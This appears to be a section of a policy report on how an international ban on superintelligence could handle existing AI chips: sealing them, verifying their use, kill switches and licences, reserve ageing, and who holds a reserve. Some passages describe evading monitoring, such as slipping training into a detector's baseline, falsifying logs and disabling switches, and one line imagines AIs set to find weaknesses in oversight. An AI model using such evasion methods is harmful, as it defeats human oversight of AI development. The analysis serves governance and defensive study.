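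The main cost of sealing the chips is the work they would have done. On the earlier assumptions, the parties would need 630,000 H100s to catch up with a defector six months from finishing. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, roughly the price in 2025, sealing that many gives up about $11 billion a year.

North Korea showed how a sealed reserve can fail. Under a 1994 agreement with the United States, it left about 8,000 spent fuel rods containing plutonium in sealed storage at Yongbyon under IAEA inspection. In December 2002 it cut the seals, disabled the cameras and expelled the inspectors. By October 2003 it had announced that it had finished extracting the plutonium, and it tested a bomb three years later. The seals worked as an alarm, because other governments knew about the breach within days, but those governments had most of a year to act and did not stop the extraction.

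They would have less time with chips. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, said that in 2024 it took 19 days from installing the first rack of its Colossus data centre to starting a training run, and 122 days to build the whole site with its 100,000 chips. A state that had stored its chips in a warehouse, away from power and cooling, would need roughly that long to reinstall them. A state that had sealed them in place might need only days.

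| | Everyday value kept | What inspectors can confirm | Rough time before a large run could start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running under watch | Most of it | Number of chips; their use, with some doubt | Hours, or weeks without fast links |
| Sealed in place | None | Number of chips; that they are off | Days |
| Sealed in a warehouse | None | Number of chips; that they cannot run | Weeks to months |

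The times in the table are judgements, and the computing itself would come on top. With a large stock that would add little.

### The draft's reply on breakout time

Scher and colleagues accept a shorter breakout time because they think the parties can track chips and check their use, so the extra time gained by shutting them all off is not clearly worth it. They add that gathering the chips in known places makes them easier to watch and, if necessary, to disable, and that a state expecting this has less reason to attempt a breakout.

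The reply is convincing for a small country, since a coalition led by the United States and China probably could shut down a few data centres in a state without nuclear weapons. But the United States and China together hold more than four fifths of the world's AI capacity. If one of them seized its own chips, the other would learn of it at once and would have to decide within days whether to bomb a nuclear power. Better inspection would not give it more time to decide. The parties could allow more time by keeping fewer chips, storing chips away from the data centres, or fitting switches that let each side disable the other's hardware.

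### What inspectors can verify now

The share of chips that the draft would allow to run depends on how well anyone can check their use. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues classify rules on data-centre computing as unverifiable if states adopted them today, but verifiable after five years of serious effort. They deliberately made pessimistic assumptions, including fast algorithmic progress and easy training across many small sites. So a ban signed in 2027 might begin with many chips switched off and allow them back on as verification technology improved.

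Inspectors can count chips, put up cameras, read electricity meters and talk to people immediately, without new technology. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of evidence. Three come from whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence. These take little preparation, though how well they work depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. The other three use features built into the chips, devices that tap the network, and sensors for things like power. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get round all of these until engineers have made substantial progress.

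AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that waiting for such devices is a mistake. It proposes that the United States and China give each other's human inspectors broad access to their AI laboratories, which it says could verify limits on development as soon as politicians wanted. This seems right for a ban on large training runs, because they occupy thousands of chips and many engineers for weeks. But both governments would have to show a rival's inspectors a great deal, and neither has agreed to that even for much less sensitive sites.

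Sensors could reduce how much the inspectors need to see. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe around the power cable of a single Nvidia H200 and recorded the current for 23.4 hours. A detector built only from recordings of permitted work (running a model or sitting idle) was set to raise an alarm at anything else. It caught all 188 episodes of training that Kimpson had hidden between stretches of permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. An earlier detector, built using examples of training, had caught only 43 per cent of one kind of disguised training.

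This is the most encouraging result so far, but it comes from one chip running a very small model. One false alarm is too few to give a reliable rate. If that rate held, a site with 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour, and inspectors would have to look for patterns across many chips instead of investigating each alarm. Kimpson also found that an operator can defeat the detector by slipping some training into the recording of permitted work that inspectors have to make first, so that the detector treats training as permitted. Adding 90 seconds of training to 28 minutes of the recording that sets the alarm level hid one kind of training completely, and the detector raised no alarms on permitted work that would have revealed the tampering. Kimpson did not test the detector against an operator who keeps adjusting the disguise to evade it.

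Other engineers want to record what goes in and out of a data centre. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) designed a device that would sit on every outside cable and compute a short fingerprint of all the data passing through it. Inspectors would keep only the fingerprints. Later they could pick some and require the operator to produce the original data in a neutral facility, where a computer would check it against the declared work. Neither side would have to trust a processor supplied by the other. Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team could build a demonstration in a few months. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper on retrofitting existing chips, likewise proposes using off-the-shelf parts, and requires guards and inspections to make sure people install them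 correctly.

The fingerprinting device is better suited to commercial rules than to a ban. Its designers say it would stop an operator from getting the results of secret work out of the building but would not stop the work itself. A state that meant to break out of the ban could train its model inside and leave it there until it expelled the inspectors.

Chips that measured and limited their own use would be better still, but they are the furthest from being ready. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 hardware mechanisms for readiness and found that the ones a treaty most needs are the least mature. Reliable metering inside the chip would take 18 months to four years to develop and about four more years to spread widely. Scher and colleagues are more hopeful. They think engineers could retrofit existing chips within one or two years of finishing development.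 Ansari suggests aiming for hardware that shows when someone has tampered with it, as nuclear seals do, because nobody can make hardware that a state cannot tamper with. That standard is sensible for catching a state that cheats in secret, but it would not stop one that leaves the treaty openly.

All this work is mainly about detecting whether a chip is training a model. It is harder to tell whether a running model is doing forbidden research. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought this mattered little because existing models did not seem able to speed up AI research much. Models now do a growing share of that research. Current sensors would classify a thousand AI systems doing such research as permitted inference, so inspectors would also need to sample the models' output, which is far more intrusive.

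No combination of these methods will eliminate the chance of missing a violation, and engineers cannot say what chance is acceptable. War on the Rocks, a website on defence and strategy, cites the nuclear test ban talks of 1963, when the United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet soil and Moscow offered three. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt to accept. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify.

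### How a reserve ages

A reserve might have to be kept for decades. Scher and colleagues say an AI chip lasts "only a few years", but that limit is largely economic. Amazon cut the accounting life of some of its servers from six years to five in 2025 because AI technology was moving so fast, while Meta lengthened its own to five and a half. Under a ban on better chips, owners would have less reason to replace old ones and would run them until they broke.

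Meta published some of the best figures on how often AI chips break. When it trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, and Meta attributed 58.7 per cent of them to the chips. If each of those had permanently disabled a chip, about 10 per cent of the chips would fail each year. Many chips probably worked again after a restart, so the true rate should be lower. The Titan supercomputer at Oak Ridge in Tennessee ran 18,688 older processors of the same general kind for almost seven years, but engineers had to rework the processor assemblies or their circuit boards three times.

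Chips should last longer in storage than in use, since heat and repeated warming and cooling do much of the damage, but the equipment around them may not. Damp air corrodes contacts. Some power-supply capacitors deteriorate after years without voltage, and engineers have to return them to full voltage slowly. An industry standard requires a heavily used data-centre drive to hold its contents for only three months without power at 40 degrees Celsius, so the software needed to start the machines would have to be kept elsewhere and copied regularly. The oldest H100s are only about four years old, and nobody knows what fraction would start after 20 years in a sealed hall.

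The hedge depends on how the reserve ages compared with the defector's chips. Suppose the parties seal 630,000 H100-equivalents and lose 5 per cent of them a year, while a defector starts with 250,000. In one case, the defector obtains newer and better chips, and its capacity grows by 15 per cent a year, net of breakdowns. In the other, it obtains no new chips and loses 10 per cent of its capacity a year because it runs them hard. All three rates are assumptions.

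| Years | Sealed reserve | Defector with a supply of better chips | Defector without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 630,000 | 250,000 | 250,000 |
| 5 | 487,000 | 503,000 | 148,000 |
| 10 | 377,000 | 1,010,000 | 87,000 |

With a supply of new chips, the defector catches up in just under five years and has nearly three times the reserve's capacity after ten. Without new chips, it falls further behind, and the reserve goes from two and a half times the defector's capacity to more than four times. Ageing therefore hurts the custodian only if somebody else is still getting chips. The defector with a supply needs fewer than 70,000 H100-equivalents in its first year, less than a day of world production at the 2026 rate. Secret progress in algorithms would make the custodian's position worse in both cases. If the defector's methods became six times more efficient in five years and the custodian could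 not copy them, even the defector with no new chips would be ahead.

The parties could keep the reserve at full strength by replacing about 31,500 H100-equivalents a year. At 2026 production rates, the world makes that many in about eight hours. But making them would require keeping an advanced factory open, and such a factory can usually make far more. The MIRI draft lets its executive council cap yearly production at a level that replaces ageing chips and permits modest growth.

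They could avoid needing a factory by sealing more chips at the start. To have 630,000 working after ten years, they would need to seal about 1.05 million, but the custodian could then build a system that requires 10^28 FLOP in under four months instead of six. Spare fans, drives and power supplies carry much less risk because they are useless for AI without the chips. For spare chips, the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran offers a model. Iran put its surplus centrifuges into storage under IAEA monitoring and could take them out only to replace machines that had failed. A similar rule could let the custodian of running chips replace failed ones with sealed ones, while the total number of chips fell every year.

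Matching a defector whose chip supply is growing would be much harder. The reserve would have to double in five years to keep its original lead, and its custodian would then be twice as dangerous. Cutting off the defector's supply would be a better use of the effort.

### What the chance to return is worth

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to build on wild land that nobody could restore afterward. They showed that people who expect to learn more about the land's value have an extra reason to wait, even if they do not mind taking risks. Economists call the benefit of being able to decide later "option value."

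Suppose, using invented numbers, that superintelligence is equally likely to turn out safe or fatal, that its value is 100 if safe and minus 1,000 if fatal, and that people will know which in ten years. Building it today has an expected value of minus 450, so a government that had to choose once and for all would refuse and get nothing. A government that can wait will build it only if it learns that superintelligence is safe, so its expected gain, and the value of the option, is 50.

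The ban itself preserves most of that. If the parties destroyed the chips and the factories, they could still build superintelligence after ten years of rebuilding. If each year of delay takes 3 per cent off the benefit, the 50 would fall to about 37. Keeping the chips is therefore worth about 13, and is not worthwhile if it adds more than about 1.3 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe. If the factories survived and rebuilding took only a year, the limit would be about 0.15 points. So Arrow and Fisher's argument supports the ban, which guards against irreversible extinction, much more strongly than it supports keeping hardware that people could rebuild.

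The example also assumes that governments will read the evidence correctly. Suppose they would mistakenly approve one fatal project in ten. The expected loss would be 50, which cancels the option's entire value. This is probably the best argument for treating an easy return as a defect. Supporters of a permanent ban expect companies with idle chips to lobby for the "safe" answer, and a government in a recession or an arms race to want to believe it. A slow return would give people longer to find the mistake. Someone who trusts future governments to be careful, or who thinks other disasters might make advanced AI urgently necessary, will put a higher value on intact chips.

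### When the parties would lift the ban

The draft leaves the conditions for lifting its restrictions open to debate. Besides a proven safety field, expert agreement and a globally monitored project, it suggests strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous models. Leaders might also want answers to mass unemployment, concentrated power and instability between states. A conference would review the agreement every three years, and every member of the executive council would have to consent to any amendment, so the United States or China alone could keep the restrictions in place.

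The draft gives no test for any of these conditions. It does not specify how many years of success are enough or which experts have to agree. A cautious government could therefore always ask for another year, and an impatient one could declare the work done.

Supporters of Plan A and of the draft have argued in public over whether this amounts to an exit plan. A defender of the draft said that it does, because it creates a body that can change the rules once researchers produce credible safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a particular system is safe enough. The defender considered anything more specific a pretence, because the people who decide will know more than anyone does now. A supporter of Plan A answered that a body that started approving AI development would simply be running Plan A. The supporter mainly objected that the draft does nothing to speed up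 practical safety research and slows it a good deal, so the conditions for leaving might never arrive. The supporter also said that such regimes often break down in war games, which makes a long wait riskier.

The defender seems right that nobody can write the final test today. But the complaint about research matters for the chips, because if safety researchers need to experiment on capable models, they need running hardware rather than a sealed reserve. Another participant suggested that these researchers could apply to the international body for computing power, and that a panel of independent researchers could confirm the need. The draft already lets its technical body make exceptions for safety evaluations. A few thousand chips set aside for this work would do more to bring about a lawful return than millions in storage, and would add much less to anyone's ability to break out of the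 ban.

A lawful return could also happen in steps. The parties might first run more of the existing models, then raise the training limit a little, and only later open the sealed halls or order new chips. A government that had destroyed its chips could follow the same order and start rebuilding when the first conditions looked likely to be met. A reserve helps most if the good news arrives suddenly, but Scher and colleagues want years of evidence before anyone acts on it.

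### Signs that retention is failing

A broken seal is the clearest warning sign, but it may have an innocent cause, such as a burst pipe or a fire that forces staff to enter a hall in a hurry. The parties should agree beforehand how soon after an emergency inspectors must be able to recount the chips, and treat a refusal to allow the recount as more serious than the broken seal. A camera may also fail for an innocent reason, so one failure means little, but several in the same building, or one just before a delivery, would justify a full count.

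Governments rarely expel inspectors without warning. They may first delay visas, object to individual inspectors or declare part of a site too sensitive to enter. Each restriction can sound reasonable, so the parties should track how long inspectors wait for access and what share of the chips they have seen in the past month. If either figure gets steadily worse, the other governments should assume they have less warning time than the agreement was meant to provide.

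Growth in exemptions would be harder to resist, because the parties would approve them lawfully. The draft allows lighter checks at military and intelligence sites, and it lets the technical body permit larger training runs for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars. Many of these uses would be good, but exempting 1 per cent of a stock of 50 million H100-equivalents would put 500,000 under weaker inspection, twice Plan A's median estimate of what China could hide. A fixed ceiling on exempt capacity across all sites would mean that each new applicant had to take its share from an existing holder.

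## Arranging for chips to be destroyed if the agreement fails

States could keep using their chips but arrange beforehand for them to be destroyed or disabled if a government broke the agreement, so that government could not use them. Under mutually assured compute destruction, each side deliberately makes its own chips easy for the other to destroy, whereas Mutual Assured AI Malfunction leaves rivals to find their own way to sabotage a dangerous project.

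### How Plan A would do it

Plan A lets the world's stock of chips grow for a decade, so it needs a way to get rid of them if the deal collapses. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, which borders China, and China would build its own in Canada. Kokotajlo says in the 80,000 Hours interview that if the deal broke down, each country could seize the other's data centres across its border. The owner's staff would presumably destroy the chips before foreign troops arrived, leaving neither country with them.

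American chips would also run only while China kept sending them an encrypted code, and Chinese chips would need codes from the United States. Kokotajlo recommends using both methods. A hacker might defeat the codes, but nobody can fake the location of a data centre. It is also unclear which method politicians would accept, since some say America would never build in Mongolia and others distrust any technical switch.

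Destroying data centres would achieve little if factories could soon replace them. Forethought explains that Plan A therefore puts chip factories and robots in special zones that the other side could easily destroy. Carrying out the threat would destroy most of the physical economy that AI had built.

If the agreement failed, each side would still have a smaller "cold storage" stock of chips kept outside the scheme, in proportions that reflect the balance before the deal. According to Forethought, the United States would hold 80 per cent of this stock, China 8 per cent and everyone else 12 per cent. The chips in use by 2040 would be divided much more evenly, at 35, 20 and 45 per cent respectively. One of the plan's authors suggests adding things to cold storage that both sides would want to survive a collapse, such as chips with a safe model's weights built into the circuits, which could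 run only that model.

### Why the sites would be near the rival

The same author fears that if the data centres were far from the rival, the two countries might fight a war over them, the owner might seize and hold them, or both sides might decide that destroying them was too much trouble. An owner that cannot defend a site has a good reason to wreck it and leave.

Kokotajlo also worries that if China had to fire missiles at data centres in northern Virginia, just outside Washington, the attack could easily start a world war. Mongolia borders only China and Russia, so American reinforcements would have to cross one of them by land or air. That makes sites there hard to defend, as the plan intends, but it would also let China hold up spare parts and new chips during any ordinary dispute.

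Scher and colleagues worry less about location. Their draft does not ask owners to build away from cities, partly because they think other parties could probably shut down a data centre without much collateral damage. That seems reasonable for a site in a small country, or one that saboteurs could cut off from its power supply, but less so for an air strike on Virginia or Inner Mongolia.

### Kill switches and licences

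The MIRI draft offers less drastic alternatives: mutual kill switches, licences that several parties must renew, and chips held in third countries. An owner whose chips were in a third country could use them over the internet but could not quickly seize them. Iran accepted something similar in 2015, when it shipped about 11 tonnes of enriched uranium to Russia.

Licences are an older idea in AI policy. The *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) included a proposal that chips should not run computations of a certain size without an unexpired licence. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, describes how a chip could enforce this. Designers would scatter thousands of tiny security circuits across the chip, each controlling a small but necessary part of its work. Each circuit would generate a random number and send it to the licence issuer, which would sign it with a secret key.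 The circuit would check the signature and then add to its allowance of operations. Every operation would use up some of the allowance, and when it ran out, the circuit would stop the work it controlled.

Nobody could reuse an old licence, because each one would match a single random number. A thief would have to disable most of the circuits without damaging the working parts beside them. Petrie estimates that 10,000 such circuits would take up only about half a per cent of a chip like the H100.

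Petrie suggests making licences last for days, so that a network failure does not stop lawful work. But on the earlier figures, the 36 million H100-equivalents that the United States could seize would need only three days to perform 10^28 FLOP, so they might finish the computing for a banned system before their licences ran out. To keep them below 10^26 FLOP after a cut-off, licences would have to expire within about 46 minutes. Under the same limit, a stock of 500,000 could have licences lasting more than two days. The parties could therefore tolerate much longer network failures if they kept fewer chips.

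A determined state could also try to remove the switches. Petrie designed them mainly to stop a secret private project with about a billion dollars, and considers stopping a government from openly unlocking its own chips a more ambitious goal. A government whose companies design the chips might leave some of the circuits out. To guard against this, Petrie proposes auditing the design and taking apart a random sample of finished chips.

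Nuclear weapons offer a partial precedent. When the Soviet Union broke up, roughly 1,900 strategic warheads were left in Ukraine, but Moscow controlled the codes. Western governments worried that Ukraine would eventually get round the controls, and pressed it to give up the warheads, which it did by 1996. A code gives the other parties time to act, but the owner may eventually find a way past it.

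### What a departing state must give up

The MIRI draft also requires a state that leaves lawfully to hand over its chips or make them permanently inoperable during its 12 months' notice. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires only three months' notice and has no comparably explicit rule about what a departing state must give up. North Korea kept its nuclear facilities when it left.

The rule is much simpler than moving data centres abroad, and it would work with a government that was tired of the ban but did not want a confrontation. A government leaving to build superintelligence would probably refuse to comply, but its refusal would at least warn the other governments, perhaps months before its notice period ended.

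If the United States gave up its 36 million H100-equivalents in equal monthly batches over a year, it would still have three million at the start of the last month, enough to reach 10^28 FLOP in 39 days. It would be safer to require a state to give up 99 per cent of its chips in the first few weeks, and to use the rest of the year to look for undeclared chips. Licences could help enforce this timetable, because the other parties could stop renewing them as soon as the state missed a deadline.

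### A breach, day by day

Suppose the United States breaks Plan A's deal in 2033, after the world's stock has grown a hundredfold from 200 million H100-equivalents. For simplicity, this example uses the shares that Forethought gives for 2040, so the United States has 7 billion working chips and China has 4 billion. The United States also has 160 million in cold storage, and China has 16 million. Every licence lasts a day.

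| Day | If the mechanism works | If it half works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | American engineers secretly start automated AI research in Mongolia and falsify the logs. | They do the same, having already disabled the switches on half their chips. |
| 1 | Chinese inspectors see that electricity use does not match the logs. | Chinese inspectors notice nothing. |
| 2 | Washington has no good explanation, and China stops sending codes. | The research continues at full speed. |
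| 3 | The American chips stop. Staff destroy them as Chinese troops approach. Washington cuts off China's codes. | Inspectors find a mismatch, but experts disagree about what it means. |
| 4 | The Chinese chips in Canada stop, and their staff destroy them too. | China stops sending codes. |
| 5 | Each side turns to its cold storage. | Half the American chips stop. Washington cuts off China's codes, and American troops try to hold the sites. |

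The Plan A team estimates, in a figure Forethought cites, that ten times as many chips make an intelligence explosion about five times faster. Suppose the explosion would take a year on America's cold storage stock alone, and that progress is steady. By this rough estimate, it would take about 26 days on 7 billion chips. If the mechanism worked, the United States would be about a ninth of the way through the explosion when its chips stopped. It would probably have copied its models by then, because the weights of a very large model fit on a few hard drives.

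| Outcome | Working chips, United States | Working chips, China | United States finishes | China finishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism works | 160 million | 16 million | After 11 months | After 5 years |
| Half the American chips keep running | 3.7 billion | 16 million | After 39 days | After 5 years |
| China ignores the switch and races from day 2 | 7.2 billion | 4 billion | After 26 days | After 40 days |

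The mechanism would give the world most of a year to stop the project, instead of a few weeks. But China would end up much further behind than if it had raced. If China cut off the codes and half the American chips kept running, it would have given up nearly all its own chips and still have only 39 days to respond. Chinese troops could improve its position by capturing or destroying the remaining sites, which is why the proposal includes vulnerable locations as well as codes.

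The figures also leave out other countries. With 45 per cent of the working chips, these countries would have about 9 billion, some fifty times the American and Chinese cold storage stocks combined. The scheme would have to cover them too. Forethought notes that if Europe placed some of its data centres within reach of China and the rest within reach of the United States, neither power alone could stop Europe. China and Europe could then start an intelligence explosion together, and the United States could not prevent it.

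By 2040 the explosion would take only about a day, so a response that took three days would be too late.

### Whether either side would act

Forethought's main doubt is whether governments would go through with destroying the chips. Nuclear deterrence works because each side expects the other to retaliate, but here the fear of retaliation would discourage China from punishing an American breach, because China would lose its own data centres too. That damage would be certain and immediate, while many people might still think the American project was safe. A few days of hesitation could be enough for the defector to win.

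Kokotajlo replies that destroying the chips has to be a serious loss, because otherwise governments would threaten it over tariffs. They should use it only to prevent something they fear more, and settle lesser disagreements through ordinary diplomacy. Kokotajlo accepts that other countries might not go through with the destruction if a new American president announced that superintelligence was now safe. In that case they would presumably have thought the risk fairly low, and the world would still have gained several years to prepare.

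This is a fair argument for Plan A over no deal, but it does not show that the threat would stop a breach. Leaders could easily underestimate the danger, and the government breaking the deal would do its best to reassure them.

Forethought suggests letting very reliable AI systems bomb the data centres when they detect a violation, without waiting for a human decision. That would remove human hesitation, but even a low rate of false alarms would be dangerous. A system with a one in 10,000 chance of a false alarm each day would have about a 30 per cent chance of bombing a data centre by mistake within ten years.

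### False alarms and unrelated quarrels

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical review of the AI Futures Project's scenario, argues that governments would lack a clear signal that the other side had broken the rules. Radar can detect a missile launch, but governments would have to rely on experts who often disagree to recognise the start of an intelligence explosion. The reviewer also thinks that governments might trigger the destruction of chips for other reasons. If China depended less on AI chips than the United States did, it could gain by making everyone lose them. Chinese leaders might also fear that an unstable American president would have the chips destroyed on impulse.

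Plan A's main protection is total research transparency. Companies would publish logs of their AI research in real time, so rivals and outside experts could spot a dangerous project much sooner than a monthly auditor could. This should help with open disagreements, but a project that falsified its logs would still be hard to recognise. Forethought adds that a defector could set millions of expert-level AIs to look for weaknesses in the monitoring, and proposes building AI models to refuse that work.

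The reviewer also complains that Plan A explains how countries could destroy each other's chips but not how they would settle disputes before that point. In the scenario, the American and Chinese leaders argue over a new training method until they agree to ban it. The reviewer asks whether the plan is to have "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". A Plan A author replied under the review that the team had debated how much structure to propose, would welcome a better system, and thought even a loose arrangement would improve on the present. That is a reasonable answer for a first draft, but no government is likely to sign an agreement on those terms.

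Licences have the advantage that the parties could suspend them without destroying any chips. After a false alarm, they could restart the chips and compensate the owner for a few lost days. But a shutdown that is easier to reverse is also more tempting to order during a trade dispute.

The number of signatures needed would also matter. If five parties held keys and the chips needed signatures from all five, any one party could stop the chips by refusing to sign. A defector with two loyal allies could keep its chips running if only three signatures were needed. In a comment included in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, considers the power to stop everyone's chips less dangerous than the power to cut off chosen opponents while exempting oneself.

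### Seizing the chips or striking first

The newsletter writer Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that vulnerable data centres could tempt a rival to seize or sabotage them. Each government might also feel pressure to use its chips before losing them. Nuclear missiles on submarines reduce that pressure because they can survive a first strike, but these data centres could not.

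The comparison overstates the gain from a surprise attack. If China destroyed the American data centres, the United States could still withhold codes and send troops into Canada, because its ability to retaliate would not depend on its chips. Each side would be more tempted to start a secret intelligence explosion before the other did.

Seizure may be a more serious problem than the plan suggests. If American staff failed to destroy their chips in time, China would capture them in working order and would already have the codes that keep them running. In the example above, China would go from 4 billion chips to 11 billion. The parties could prevent this by requiring a code from the owner as well as one from the rival, so that captured chips would stop working whichever side held them. Staff would also need a quick way to destroy the chips, and inspectors would have to test it.

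Forethought is more worried that the owner would defend its data centres. The owner could secretly disable the switches, then fly in troops and disrupt the rival's forces. Forethought therefore suggests keeping the owner's armed forces out of the host country and the surrounding area. That would make the sites easier to destroy, but also easier for the rival to capture.

### The host countries

Friedman says Plan A treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations, although both countries have their own interests. Kyle Corbitt, one of the critics in the survey, cannot imagine Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centres, especially if the stated reason is that Canada is easy for the United States to attack. Zvi does not think getting voters to accept them would be especially hard if the economics worked out.

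Kokotajlo says the parties could choose other hosts, and expects many countries to want the role. Mongolia, which has almost no AI industry, might receive money, part ownership of the data centres and the right to see what happens inside them. It would also gain the power to destroy the chips on its soil, which Kokotajlo considers a large concession by the owners.

A Mongolian government could threaten to cut the electricity to win better terms, or China could press it to do so. If Canada refused entry to American troops, the United States would have to choose between invading an ally and leaving the Chinese chips intact. The treaty would need to give each side a right of entry in advance, and voters in each host country would have to accept that foreign soldiers might use it.

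### What would change under a permanent ban

A ban would make some of these problems easier. The parties would not be adding chips, so an explosion would take longer and the others would have more time to respond. They would lose less by destroying 50 million chips than by destroying the billions on which Plan A's economy would come to depend, so the threat would be easier to believe. The rule they had to enforce would also be clearer. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would have to establish whether somebody was training a model above 10^24 FLOP, which is simpler than judging whether a new research method is too dangerous.

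The rule for departing states would stay the same, but siting would work better for sealed chips than for running ones. A million H100s in use draw about 1.3 gigawatts, a large share of what Mongolia's power stations can produce. When switched off, they need only a guarded warehouse. A reserve of 630,000 H100s in standard eight-chip servers would weigh around 10,000 tonnes, which a few freight trains could carry.

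Cold storage would need a different purpose under a ban. Plan A uses it to restore the pre-deal balance, but restoring that balance under a ban would give the United States tens of millions of chips and restart the race. If each side kept only 100,000 chips, it would need about three years to reach 10^28 FLOP. A side that also had 250,000 hidden chips, Plan A's median estimate for China, would need only 11 months. The mechanism cannot destroy undeclared chips, so a breakdown would favour whoever had hidden the most. Larger cold storage stocks would reduce that advantage but also shorten everyone's breakout time.

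Licences would require manufacturers to build Petrie's circuits into new chips. Engineers could add a weaker version to many existing chips by changing their firmware, the basic software that controls them, but a skilled attacker might need to defeat only one part of each chip. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that mechanisms able to withstand a state cheating in secret would take two to five years to develop.

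The parties could allow one final batch of chips with strong switches and destroy the old ones as the replacements arrived. If the United States and China kept 500,000 H100-equivalents each, factories could make the batch in about 11 days at the 2026 rate. But the factories would have to stay open, or be ready to reopen, until engineers had finished the design. In the meantime, the old chips would have to stay under ordinary inspection or be kept switched off where their owner could not easily reach them.

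## Who would hold retained chips and how their power could be limited

If states destroyed most of the world's AI chips and kept a reserve, whoever held the reserve would be best placed to break the ban. With 600,000 H100-equivalents, the holder could perform 10^28 FLOP in about six months, while its rivals might need years to find or make enough chips. According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), computing power is already contested because governments can withhold it from one another.

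An agreement would have to settle who owned the chips, who could order their use, and which country they were in. Ownership would matter least in a crisis, because American troops could take a data centre in Texas within hours even if an international body owned it.

### Five possible custodians

| Custodian | Who could seize the chips | Who could block their use | Who has no say |
|---|---|---|---|
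| Private owners under inspection | The host government, or company insiders | The host government and its courts | Most other countries |
| Each state holding its own | The state already has them | Nobody, short of sabotage or force | States without a stock |
| A joint US-China council | Whichever of the two hosts the site | Either government | Everyone else |
| An international body | The host government, or the body's own staff | Whoever its voting rules favour | Non-members and outvoted members |
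| Third countries | The host, or a stronger neighbour | The host, by cutting the power | Anyone outside the contract |

Private owners can challenge a government seizure in court, but a ruling takes time. In April 1952 President Truman seized most of America's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled the seizure unlawful 55 days later. If a government seized today's stock of AI chips for a banned project, a ruling that took 55 days would come far too late to stop it. The ruling would come in time only if the government had fewer than about 2 million H100-equivalents to seize.

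Companies may also guard the chips poorly. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, reported that no AI company then met the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. This meant that none could be expected to stop criminal gangs or a disloyal employee.

If each state held its own chips, it could use them without anyone's permission, either against a state that broke the ban or to start a banned project itself. A joint council could formally prevent this, but the government whose territory held the chips could still seize them. Belfield proposes another kind of joint custody, in which the United States, its allies and private companies would run the largest training projects together. He expects this to be more legitimate and less open to misuse than a purely corporate or national project. China would probably see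 little difference between this arrangement and American custody.

The IAEA's uranium reserve in Kazakhstan is a working example of international custody. Since 2019 the agency has kept 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium at a plant there for countries that cannot get reactor fuel elsewhere. Its governing board set the conditions for release in advance, so the director general can act during a crisis without calling a vote. But stolen AI chips would be easier to misuse than this uranium, because they would need only power, cooling and cables, while the uranium would have to be enriched further with special equipment before anyone could make a bomb from it.

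Third countries can become unstable. After the failed coup in Turkey in July 2016, Turkish authorities cut the mains power to Incirlik air base for about a week and arrested its Turkish commander. Independent analysts believed the United States was storing about 50 nuclear bombs there. If the base had held chips instead, a power cut would at least have stopped anyone from using them, but whoever won the struggle could have switched the power back on.

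### The Executive Council in the MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues would let private companies keep their chips. A technical body would inspect them, and an Executive Council would make the main decisions. The council would begin with two members, the United States and China, and could act only if both agreed. It would appoint the technical body's Director-General for a four-year term, renewable once, and could dismiss them at any time. Council members would fund the regular budget, and each could veto the technical body's decisions.

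Inspectors from both governments would also have to give written approval, on site, before any training run above 10^22 FLOP began. The technical body would have to pass everything it learned to both governments, unfiltered. Other members could raise concerns, request inspections and recommend amendments, but the council could turn them down. It could invite some of them to its debates, where they could speak but not vote. It could add new council members only if both existing ones agreed.

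The council could end up responsible for a common reserve, although the draft does not create one. Chips that a departing state gave up intact would go to a place under council-approved control, but the draft does not specify who would guard them. The council's decisions need consensus, with no exception for a member that is leaving or has been accused. If the United States withdrew, it could therefore reject every location that China suggested for the American chips. The draft also anticipates hardware that would let the council disable chips remotely if nobody could verify their use, but the United States and China could each veto an order to disable their own chips.

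Scher and colleagues admit that governments could use parts of the plan, such as centralising AI infrastructure, monitoring training runs and tracking researchers, for authoritarian ends. But they argue that the present course is worse, because a private company would probably build superintelligence with little public oversight. If the system obeyed its makers, they say, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology ever made. To limit the new powers, they suggest giving several countries a say, defining each power narrowly and making its use public.

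If they are right about the present course, this is a good reason to prefer the ban to no ban. It helps less in choosing a custodian, because destroying nearly all the chips under a ban would also prevent those ten people from building superintelligence, and would leave governments with less infrastructure to misuse.

### An international body that states could switch off

The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy (MSADS), a 2026 proposal, would give most of the chips used for advanced AI to an International Organization Controlling Compute Resources (IOCCR) and let governments stop that body if it misbehaved. The IOCCR would keep the chips at a few monitored sites and develop AI there that it considered safe, and members would use the results for approved purposes. MSADS is a plan for controlled development rather than a ban, but it is one of the few proposals that explain in any detail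 how to restrain a custodian.

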